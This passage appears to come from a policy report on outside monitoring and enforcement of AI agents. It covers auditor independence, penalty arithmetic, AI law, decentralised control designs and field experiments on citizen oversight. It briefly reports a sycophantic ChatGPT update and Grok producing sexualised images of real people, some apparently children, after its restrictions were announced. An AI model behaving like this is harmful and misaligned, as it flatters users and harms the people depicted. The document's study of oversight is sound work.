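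Their main example involves six factories and three lakes. The factories release waste one after another, and each can choose between two of the lakes. The fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can spread its own waste evenly, with one load in each lake. The other agent's factories can add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives more than three. If the fish die, each agent could have prevented it alone, so the process has 2-oversight.

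Under this arrangement, if one agent is faulty or corrupt, the other can still save the fish alone. In general, (k + 1)-oversight protects against k colluding parties. Mohsen and Naumov also prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, it can be achieved by dividing the decisions among just k agents.

An administrator could apply the idea to the travel agent by requiring three separate approvals before certifying it as compliant. A citizen panel would approve the screens, an auditor the payment records, and a back-checker a sample of both. Each could block the certificate, so a false one would be issued only if all three failed. The protection still depends on how well they can detect problems, because an approver who doesn't know about a problem has no reason to block the certificate.

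More vetoes also mean more wrongful refusals. If each of the three independently blocks a compliant operator 5 per cent of the time, the operator will fail to get its certificate about 14 per cent of the time. A corrupt participant could also demand money for its approval. The operator would need a way to appeal, for instance to a new, randomly selected panel, but that would give the panel power to override all three vetoes.

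### Grading independence

People often describe an auditor as simply independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions. One is who could falsify the evidence, the scale applied earlier to the travel agent's logs. The others are who controls the auditor and what technology it shares with the system under audit:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the audited system |
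|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator, reviewing its own work | The same AI model, instructions, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team within the operator | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | An outside party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI components, and the auditor obtains its data separately |

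The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it relies on the travel agent's own model, because the auditor may then have the same blind spots as the agent. If the operator or auditor does not disclose which technology it uses, the grade for shared technology cannot exceed 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how much these differences might matter. An internal team using a related AI model and the operator's logs would find and report about 6 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. An external firm with separate technology and secure records would report 77 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of fault. The researchers based these figures on assumed values and did not test any real agents.

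At least one of those assumptions looks optimistic. In the calculation, an outside auditor paid by the operator has a 90 per cent chance of reporting a fault it has found. Gujarat's auditors worked under that arrangement before the reform, and they reported that about 16 per cent of readings were above the legal limit, while back-checks found 44 per cent above it. The comparison is rough, because some of those auditors probably never took the measurements. But it suggests that the difference between grades 2 and 3 for control of the auditor may be much larger than in the model.

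## From a finding to a consequence for the operator

Suppose the administrator finds that 1 per cent of the invented travel agent's sessions contained an unlabelled sponsored offer, ten times the limit. The company can ignore this unless someone makes ignoring it costly. The routes for doing so, from mildest to strongest, differ in who decides and how much proof they need:

| Route | Who decides | What proof it takes | How the operator can respond |
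|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The administrator | Enough to defend the claim if the operator sues | Comment beforehand, publish a rebuttal, sue for defamation |
| Loss of customers | Each customer | Whatever persuades that customer | Offer evidence or a guarantee |
| Contract penalty or deposit | The contract partner, then an arbitrator or court | Whatever the contract specifies | Use the contract's dispute procedure |
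| Complaint to a regulator | The regulator | A credible suspicion to open a case, and full proof for a penalty | Submit evidence, appeal to a court |
| Lawsuit | A judge or jury | Usually that the claim is more likely true than not | Contest the evidence, appeal |
| Order to stop | A court or regulator | Usually a serious risk as well as a violation | Ask for a hearing, fix the fault, appeal |

The administrator can publish a finding without anyone's permission, so it has to provide the fairness that a court otherwise would. It can send the operator the finding and the evidence a few weeks before publication and print the operator's reply alongside the result. Publicity can also lead a regulator to act, as it did in the experiment with Chinese factories described in the next section.

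Customers can leave an operator without proving that it did anything wrong, but individual travellers rarely read audit reports. Organisations that buy AI systems are better placed to act on them. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital that collects clinicians' reports about an AI system for writing medical notes. If the reports show that it makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital can tell the supplier and warn its own staff.

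Such a buyer can also write the measure into its contract. An employer that uses the travel agent for staff trips might require the operator to deposit $50,000 with a third party and forfeit it if observers find seven or more failures in 3,000 random sessions. Both sides then know beforehand what counts as proof. But American and English courts can refuse to enforce an agreed sum far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

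A regulator can impose penalties that no customer agreed to. Consumer authorities are the obvious place to complain about missing advertising labels. EU consumer law forbids search results that hide paid placement, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A complainant doesn't have to prove the case but usually cannot force the regulator to take it up.

In a lawsuit, the claimants decide whether the case goes ahead, but they normally have to show that the violation harmed them. A traveller who paid $15 too much for a hotel has little reason to sue alone, so small losses usually need a class action, in which one case covers many people. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the claimants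 argue the incident's autonomous nature is no defence. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

An order to stop can harm customers as well as the operator, so courts and regulators ask for more than a past violation. An American court deciding whether to halt conduct before a trial considers how likely the claimant is to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, how the order would affect each side, and the public interest. A narrow order is easier to justify. The court could forbid the travel agent to show paid offers until it labels them, but let it keep booking flights.

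### How much proof a sample supplies

The usual standard in a civil lawsuit, "more likely than not", is lower than the 95 per cent confidence that statisticians often require. The travel agent had four failures in 3,000 sessions, fewer than the seven needed for 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is above its limit. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above the limit would be about 82 per cent.

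That starting assumption favors the accuser, because four failures are weaker evidence if most operators comply. Courts rarely reason this way, and they would also want to know how the observers drew the sample and whether the operator could check the failed sessions. The administrator should keep the selection formula, the screens, the individual assessments and the payment records for as long as an appeal is possible.

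More serious consequences can require more evidence. Four failures could justify a larger sample, while a fine might require seven failures and confirmation from payment records. People who had no part in the original finding should hear any appeal, and they should be able to examine a new sample as well as the old one.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that what deters an offender is the expected penalty, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a violation gains the operator g, and the operator pays a penalty F with probability p, the violation is unprofitable when

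p × F > g, or F > g / p

If the enforcer catches 5 per cent of violations, the penalty has to exceed 20 times the gain. An unlabelled offer that earns the travel company an extra $2 would require a fine of more than $40. If only half the violations that observers catch lead to a fine, because the regulator is busy or the finding fails on appeal, the fine has to exceed $80.

Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence too. Suppose an honest operator has to pay with probability q. Honesty saves a company only the difference between the two risks, so the condition becomes

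(p − q) × F > g

If a dishonest company has a 5 per cent chance of being penalised (p) and an honest one has a 1 per cent chance (q), the penalty has to exceed 25 times the gain from dishonesty to deter it. If q is also 5 per cent, no penalty deters dishonesty, because honest and dishonest companies pay equally often. An enforcer with unreliable findings should therefore make them more reliable before it raises the fines.

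Random sampling lets an enforcer avoid fines that are very large multiples of the gain from each violation. Observers who check 3,000 of a million sessions see only 0.3 per cent of them, so a fine for each violation they saw would have to be more than 333 times the gain. But they can also use the sample to estimate the total number of violations. If they find 30, the best estimate is 10,000 for the month, worth $20,000 to the company, and the enforcer can base the penalty on that total.

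The penalty still has to allow for months that nobody checks. If the administrator checks one month in four at random, the penalty must exceed four months' gain, or $80,000. A cautious enforcer might count only the failures at the bottom of the 95 per cent confidence interval, about 6,700, and would have to charge about $12 for each to exceed that amount.

Legal limits can make such penalties impossible. New York's RAISE Act, a new law on advanced AI, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If a developer has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, that fine deters only violations worth less than $50,000, although the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for most violations is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the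 maximum is €300 million, which at the same odds would deter violations worth up to €15 million.

The arithmetic leaves out lost reputation, which may cost a company more than the fine, and managers who misjudge their chances of being caught. It also holds only if the company can pay. A small operator can lose no more than it owns, so raising the fine beyond that amount does not deter it further, which is one reason to require a deposit or insurance.

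### Products that changed after outside findings

Companies have sometimes changed AI products without any penalty. The best-measured case is the Gender Shades audit of 2018, which tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Its authors gave the companies their results before publication. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies had released new versions. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

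| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The follow-up also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. For the same group, Amazon's software was wrong 31.4 per cent of the time and Kairos's 22.5 per cent. Publicity seems to have led the companies named in the first audit to improve much more than their competitors, but other differences between the companies may explain some of that gap. Both audits used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other faces. Better accuracy did not settle whether anyone should use such software. Amazon disputed the findings, arguing that the test did not reflect how customers should use its product.

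OpenAI acted faster in April 2025, when it withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update described earlier. In a review published that May, OpenAI wrote that some of its testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. The complaints changed both the product and the company's stated procedure. But OpenAI made every decision itself, and it could undo the fault simply by restoring the previous version.

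X made a less complete change to Grok, its built-in chatbot. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Victims, journalists and researchers documented the images. On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

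The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the full set were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Reuters reporters then tested the new restrictions with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, although far fewer were appearing in its public replies. Without the repeat test, outsiders could have judged the restrictions only by the company's announcement.

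In all three cases the fault was easy to demonstrate and embarrassing. A missing advertising label is neither, and fixing it would cost the travel company money every month, so publicity alone is less likely to be enough.

### What current AI law offers outside observers

Under the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to an investigation or a penalty against the operator. Before ordering an operator to correct or withdraw a system, the authority must normally give the operator at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent.

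Complaints can succeed only where the Act imposes a duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Those duties would probably never apply to the travel agent, and in June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

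The Act has a separate alert procedure for the general-purpose models on which agents run. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The AI Office can then request information and evaluate the model, and the European Commission can ultimately require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Outside observers cannot issue such an alert, but they can give the panel evidence. A company that builds products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.

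Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this division of work harder. One company may supply the model, another may build the agent and a third may run it, and national authorities and the AI Office divide responsibility for them. An observer who finds a fault in the travel agent may not know which company caused it or which authority to tell.

American state laws concentrate on the largest developers and the most serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also tells the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report them. But the definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in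 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would help outsiders most directly, by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Duball reports that President Trump opposes federal legislation.

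#### The White House Accord

The administration relies instead on an agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, adopt internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the agreement a positive step in many ways, though one that left questions open.

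The agreement originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories have since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

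Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the agreement also does not define who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree on a narrow scope, and receive a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules. The signatories choose and pay their auditors, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Outside observers have no right under the agreement to submit evidence to those auditors or read their conclusions.

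### Citizen suits and rewards for informers

Other fields of law let private people do part of the enforcer's work. Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, anyone whom illegal pollution affects can sue the polluter. The procedure has several safeguards:

1. The citizen gives the polluter, the federal environmental agency and the state 60 days' notice.
2. If the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court, the citizen cannot bring a separate case.
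3. If the citizen wins, the court can order the polluter to stop and to pay a penalty, which goes to the US Treasury.
4. The court can make the polluter pay the citizen's legal costs.

The notice gives the polluter time to comply, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that citizens cannot sue over violations wholly in the past. Together, these rules protect companies that correct their mistakes, but they also weaken deterrence by letting a company pollute until it receives the notice.

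Citizens could win many of these cases because the Act makes permit holders measure their own discharges and file reports that the public can read. Plaintiffs often needed only to compare a company's figures with its permit. A citizen suit over the travel agent would be far harder to win without a similar duty to publish its rate of unlabelled offers, or at least to open its logs to an auditor.

Informer rewards are more useful where the evidence is secret. The False Claims Act, which dates from 1863, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The case stays sealed for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over. A successful informer receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government takes over, and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. The defendant pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.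 By the earlier arithmetic, triple damages alone deter fraud only if the government catches at least a third of it, so the reward matters mainly because it raises the chance of detection.

The Act could apply if a public agency bought the travel agent because of a knowingly false promise about labels. An employee with access to the payment instructions would be a more valuable informant than a thousand customers. California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation for reporting serious risks, but it does not pay them.

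People who film a truck idling illegally in New York City, which in most places means for more than three minutes, can receive a quarter of the fine, typically $87.50 out of $350. The offence suits this scheme because a video with a visible time proves it, and the truck's owner can contest the fine before a tribunal. The city received more than 100,000 complaints in 2024, many of them from a small number of regular participants. An observer network that paid for reports of unlabelled offers should also expect many of them to come from a few regular participants.

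Britain had a general version of this system until Parliament abolished it in 1951. For centuries, English statutes had let "common informers" sue offenders and keep part of the penalty, and some informers used the threat of a case to extort money. The American rules reduce this danger by requiring notice, letting the government intervene, or sending the penalty to the Treasury.

### Automatic and decentralised enforcement

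Some proposals would reduce the need for a regulator or court by building the consequence into the technology. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a global register of agents that would run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. Each agent would hold a digital certificate of compliance. Outside data services would report on its behaviour, and validators would check the reports. Validators would deposit tokens beforehand and lose them if they approved false data. Programs called smart contracts would compare the results with fixed standards and could automatically withdraw the certificate, impose a fine or freeze the agent.

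Automatic penalties are fast, and an operator cannot lobby the program that imposes them. But the program depends entirely on the reports it receives. In the earlier example of an AI monitor, only 8 per cent of flags were correct, so a smart contract that fined the travel company for each flag would fine it wrongly more than nine times in ten.

Under ETHOS, the framework proposed by Chaffer and colleagues, disputes would go to a decentralised court with jurors recruited through financial incentives. They expect the permanent record to remove disagreement about the facts, but it would not if the operator entered false data from the start. Many disputes also concern judgement. In their own example, an AI agent distributing relief supplies sends them to large cities because deliveries there are cheaper, and neglects remote communities. A perfect record would show where the supplies went, but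 people would still have to decide whether that was unfair. ETHOS is an untested concept, and it places personal assistants in its lowest risk class, where operators certify themselves.

*Open Watchbot Transparency*, a working draft, proposes AI auditors whose code anyone can inspect and improve. Companies would voluntarily let these "watchbots" examine their systems from the inside. A watchbot would give the operator a detailed private report and publish a version without confidential data. Inside access could reveal faults that no single answer shows. Suppose a health insurer's model drafts 100 reasonable treatment plans for each patient, and another program always picks one of the cheapest. Each plan might pass an audit, but a watchbot with access to the selection step could detect the bias.

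The draft deliberately requires no legal authority, so the only consequence is a loss of trust. Companies with something to hide can decline to take part, unless a customer or regulator makes participation a condition. The draft also lists unsolved problems, including who pays, who is liable when a watched system fails, and whether a service must stop when no watchbot is available. If it must, an attacker could shut the service down by overloading its watchbots.

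#### Control through computing power

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, offer the most precise of the three designs. The people whom an agent affects decide periodically whether it may run, by contributing money or credits for or against it. The system measures each side's support as

support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

where each c is one person's contribution. This gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. Five supporters who contribute 4 each have a support of (5 × 2)², or 100. A single opponent who contributes 36 has a support of 36, so the agent may run even though its supporters contributed only 20 in total.

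The agent needs a minimum level of support and a sufficient lead over the opposition. It needs a larger lead to start running than to keep running, so small changes do not keep switching it on and off. If it passes, it receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing over a limited period. The computing allowance rises with the agent's lead, up to a ceiling set by independent safety evaluations. The chip checks the licence and stops when the allowance or the period runs out. An operator therefore could not simply ignore a decision the way it can ignore a published finding.

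The operator also puts down a deposit. If the agent causes verified harm, the deposit goes to the people harmed. In return, the operator's liability is capped at that amount as long as it stays within the licence. Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the result was harmful, so people must decide that. Anyone could challenge a proposed finding of harm within a set period and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. Chandra and colleagues also recommend that a decision to halt the agent lead to a pause and a review with a fair hearing, instead of an instant shutdown.

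The voting formula depends on reliable identity checks, which the paper assumes. If the opponent in the example split the 36 into four accounts of 9, the opposition's support would rise from 36 to 144 and the agent would lose. The compensation rule pays only harmed people who had contributed against the agent, so a harmed person who trusted it or never heard about the vote would receive nothing. The capped deposit deters harm only if it exceeds the operator's gain divided by the chance that a finding of harm survives appeal.

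Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms. A deposit cannot compensate for them and a pause comes too late, so the safety ceiling has to prevent such an agent from running, however much support it has. They consider the design suitable for agents with a definite community and reversible effects, such as one that allocates a town's electricity, and unsuitable for weapons, general-purpose chatbots and personal assistants. The travel agent would also be a poor fit, because its customers keep changing and don't belong to a common group. The main unsolved problem is that an agent might influence the people who vote on it.

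### Vigilantes, false complaints and unclear authority

Critics of citizen enforcement fear vigilantism, in which an angry crowd accuses and punishes a company before anyone has weighed the evidence. Separating the roles addresses much of this concern, because observers assess sessions without choosing the penalty, and the enforcer hears the operator before imposing one. But publishing an accusation punishes the operator immediately, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the accusation. An administrator should therefore apply a stricter standard to public accusations than to confidential complaints, except where customers need an urgent warning.

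AI has also made false complaints easy to produce. If the number of complaints triggered a penalty, a rival could get the travel company penalized by generating 10,000 in an afternoon. An administrator who uses complaints only to decide where to look can ask for the session's receipt number, check 200 complaints at random and find that almost none are genuine. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent for dealing with repeat offenders by requiring online platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones.

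The objection about authority is harder to answer. Nobody elected the administrator, and an operator may reasonably ask why it should accept a volunteer body's measure, sample or verdict. Observers need no special authority to examine and publish what they can lawfully see, but they need a contract, a law or a court order to obtain private records, take a deposit or stop an agent. Technology does not remove that requirement. In the design by Chandra and colleagues, the real authority is whoever holds the key that signs the computing licences, and someone still has to decide who should hold it and who can overrule them.

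## What citizen monitoring and public audits have achieved elsewhere

Researchers have run several field experiments on outside monitoring of factories, clinics, road projects and town governments, but apparently none on citizen oversight of AI agents. In the best of these experiments, the places to be monitored were chosen at random, so later differences between monitored and unmonitored places were probably due to the monitoring. The results range from a fall of more than 60 per cent in violations to no measurable effect.

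### Public and private complaints about Chinese factories

The largest experiment covered 24,620 Chinese industrial plants that produce more than 75 per cent of the country's industrial emissions. Each plant has automatic meters, and since 2013 local authorities have had to publish the hourly readings beside the plant's legal limits. Regulators and the public could therefore see every violation, but more than a third of the plants still broke a limit at some point in 2019.

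In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) first questioned local regulators, who described two pressures. Their political superiors wanted factories to keep producing, which favoured leniency, but a protest over pollution could end a regulator's career. The researchers therefore expected public complaints to have more effect than those only the regulator could see.

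They divided the plants at random. About one-seventh formed a control group, and the project did not complain about their violations. For five-sevenths, a volunteer complained privately, through a direct message, the government's website or hotline, or a phone call to the plant. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. Public and private complaints used much the same wording.

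From May to December 2020, the project followed the same routine every day:

1. A program compared each plant's average readings over the previous 24 hours with its limits.
2. Graduate students, who did not know which group a plant belonged to, checked every apparent violation. Meters can give false high readings when production stops.
3. Volunteers from three environmental organisations sent the complaints, waiting until the following week before complaining again about a violation that continued.
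4. The volunteers recorded any reply.

The raw data contained 12,596 apparent violations, but the students checked them and confirmed only 5,366, or 43 per cent. A group that published the unchecked list would have accused companies wrongly more often than not. The volunteers sent 2,941 complaints.

| Change compared with the control group | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | 24% lower | 62% lower |
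| Concentration of sulphur dioxide in air emissions | No significant change | 12.2% lower |
| Concentration of organic pollution in waste water | No significant change | 3.7% lower |

On an average day, 0.94 per cent of control plants broke an emissions limit, compared with about 0.71 per cent of plants that faced private complaints and 0.36 per cent of those that faced public ones. Almost all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the weeks before the experiment. Many of them cut their emissions to less than 40 per cent of the limit. They already owned the equipment to clean their emissions but had been switching it off to save energy, so they could comply mostly by turning it on.

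The researchers tested the effect of visibility by paying a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts. The other posts received fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to 15.5 per cent of the ordinary posts, and the reply rate for promoted posts was about 6 percentage points higher. Replies to promoted posts were also twice as long, and documented inspections or audits of the plant rose by nearly 65 per cent. Threatening to take a private complaint to a higher level of government made no significant difference, probably because higher officials could already see complaints on the official platform.

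Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest. Officials nearer the end of a five-year term, when promotions usually happen, had presided over more violations before the experiment and responded more strongly to public complaints during it. However, a formal reply was not a reliable sign that a complaint had worked. Public posts received replies at a rate well below the 39 per cent across all channels, but changed the plants' behaviour far more.

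Regulators worked harder on the promoted posts because a marketing company had manufactured support for them, and a company's rival could buy the same support for a false complaint. An observer network that wants regulators to trust its findings cannot buy support, but it can ask real customers to endorse a finding publicly.

Inspectors might have dealt with the complaints by neglecting other plants. To test this, the researchers opened 95 per cent of plants to complaints in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Control plants did not pollute measurably more in the 95 per cent cities, as they should have if inspectors had only shifted their attention. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was about 3.5 per cent lower in the 95 per cent cities, although that estimate is imprecise.

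Sending a complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that complaining publicly about every violation in China would require about 170,000 yuan of labour a year and cut emissions worth at least 360 million yuan at the country's pollution tax rates. The comparison leaves out companies' compliance costs and the cost of finding and checking violations. It also assumes that regulators would respond to tens of thousands of posts as they did to a few hundred, although each post might get less attention if there were so many.

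### Clinics in Uganda

The Chinese volunteers appealed to a regulator with the power to punish. In Uganda, researchers tested whether citizens could improve a public service by pressuring its staff directly.

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied 50 rural clinics in Uganda. In half of the communities, local organisations gave residents a report card on their clinic and held meetings at which residents and staff agreed on improvements. A year later, residents were monitoring their clinics more closely and using them more, and deaths among children under five were about 33 per cent lower than in the comparison communities. The researchers later tried a cheaper version with meetings but no information about staff performance, and it improved neither care nor health. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* gives a total of 75 clinics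 for this work.

Ten years after the original programme, a much larger trial copied it as closely as possible. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, studied 187 clinics, comparing those that received the full programme with those that received none of it, and followed 7,288 households. Facilitators presented each clinic's report card to a village meeting of about 100 people on average. Residents and staff each drew up a plan, then met to agree on a joint one. The facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

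After 20 months, child deaths had not fallen, and people used the clinics no more than before. The trial was large enough to rule out even quite small effects on either. Care improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations. Clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines, and patients were 2.3 points more likely to say that someone had explained their diagnosis clearly.

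Citizen pressure does not explain those gains, because residents neither monitored the staff more nor complained more. Fewer than one household in five had heard of the meetings. Residents also could not discipline nurses, or tell whether missing medicine had been stolen or the government had never delivered it. Raffler and colleagues think the staff improved because the programme made them feel watched or showed them how they compared with other clinics. Care improved nearly twice as much where local health officials, who can discipline staff, attended the meetings. Those clinics may have differed in other ways, since the officials chose whether to attend.

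The two trials may have had different results partly because child mortality had more room to fall in the earlier one. In 2004, about 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five, compared with 59 when the later trial began. In the later trial, deaths fell significantly around the clinics where they had been most common. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where child mortality was higher still, also reduced deaths, but without increasing citizen pressure. Chance could also have contributed to the difference, because a trial of 50 clinics gives a less precise estimate than one of 187.

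The trials measured different steps in the same process, and the distinction applies to AI too. A network of observers could make an operator more careful by being present, even if its findings never led to a penalty. Raffler and colleagues doubt that this effect would last once staff realised that no penalty was coming.

### Government audits in Indonesia and Brazil

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment on Java that compared citizen participation with professional audits. It followed 608 villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically worth about $8,800. Corrupt officials could bill for gravel that never arrived or for wages they never paid.

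To measure the theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. They then compared their estimate of the true cost with the village's accounts. Olken also had test roads built to find out how much gravel disappears during honest building work. Missing spending averaged 24 per cent.

Before building began, Olken told a random selection of villages that government auditors would certainly inspect the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 per cent. The warning cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third of what would otherwise have disappeared. Auditors rarely found enough evidence to prove a crime, and prosecutions were uncommon, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, where thieves might have to return the money.

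Almost 20 per cent of spending still went missing in the audited villages. Project officials there also gave more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a kind of corruption that auditors were less likely to challenge.

Other villages, also chosen at random, were helped to monitor the project themselves. Officials already had to explain their spending at an open meeting before they could collect the next instalment, but only 30 to 50 people usually came, mostly from the village elite. Olken had hundreds of invitations delivered in each of these villages, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent as a result. Some of the villages also received anonymous comment forms, which were summarised at the meeting. People then discussed corruption more openly, but missing spending did not fall significantly on average.

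Invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. Olken's explanation is that workers had a personal reason to check their pay, while missing gravel cost each person too little to complain about. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out. Elsewhere, village leaders could direct them to their supporters. The travel company in the invented example could do much the same if it chose which customers received the administrator's survey.

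In Brazil, audits had effects that lasted beyond the project under inspection. Since 2003, the federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spend a week or two examining accounts and visiting building sites. The government publishes their report online and sends it to prosecutors, the police and the local council.

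*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that the lottery had selected more than once with those being audited for the first time. Both groups had faced the same odds of selection, but those with an earlier audit had about 8 per cent less corruption. In places with local media to spread news of audits, each additional audited neighbour also reduced corruption by about 7.5 per cent.

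The 8 per cent effect in Brazil is smaller than the 8 percentage point effect in Indonesia, but the two are responses to different threats of audit. Indonesian officials knew that auditors were coming, whereas Brazilian mayors only had reason to think that another audit was more likely than they had supposed. In a Brazilian experiment closer to Olken's, which Avis and colleagues cite, the audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

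An audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20 per cent. Avis and colleagues modelled how mayors weigh the risks, and attribute 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to fear of legal action and similar penalties, and much less to fear of losing an election. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but the paper's simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. The audits did not reduce ordinary mismanagement, perhaps because the threat of prosecution does little to make officials more competent.

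These were professional auditors, like those in Gujarat, so neither result shows that citizens could have done the work. But in both countries the auditors made the results public, and the consequences came partly from people who read or heard them.

### Forests and water that communities share

Monitors who also set and enforce the rules may need no outside authority. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) combined six coordinated trials in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In 400 communities, organisers helped residents start regular checks of a shared forest or water source and report the results to other users, while another 347 communities served as a comparison. Over about a year, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource, and users became better informed and more satisfied with how the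 community managed it.

Most communities took up the monitoring, but *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports low uptake across 80 communities in Ceará, a dry state in north-eastern Brazil, despite careful preparation. Uptake was least likely where residents or their leaders found it hard to coordinate. Groundwater is also difficult to see and measure, so it resembles an AI agent's behaviour more closely than a forest does. An administrator who gives volunteers a recording tool cannot assume they will use it.

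### Misconduct that moves to unwatched places

Even successful monitoring may only push misconduct elsewhere. Ichino and Schündeln (2012) tested for this in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, which examined voter registration in Ghana before the 2008 election. Civic groups sent observers to randomly chosen registration areas to watch for improper registrations that political parties might organise.

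Comparing watched and unwatched areas can overstate what observers prevent, because cheating may move from one to the other. Suppose a party plans 100 false registrations in each of two areas, and observers arrive in one. If the party moves ten registrations to the other area, the totals become 90 and 110. The observers seem to have prevented 20 false registrations, although there are still 200.

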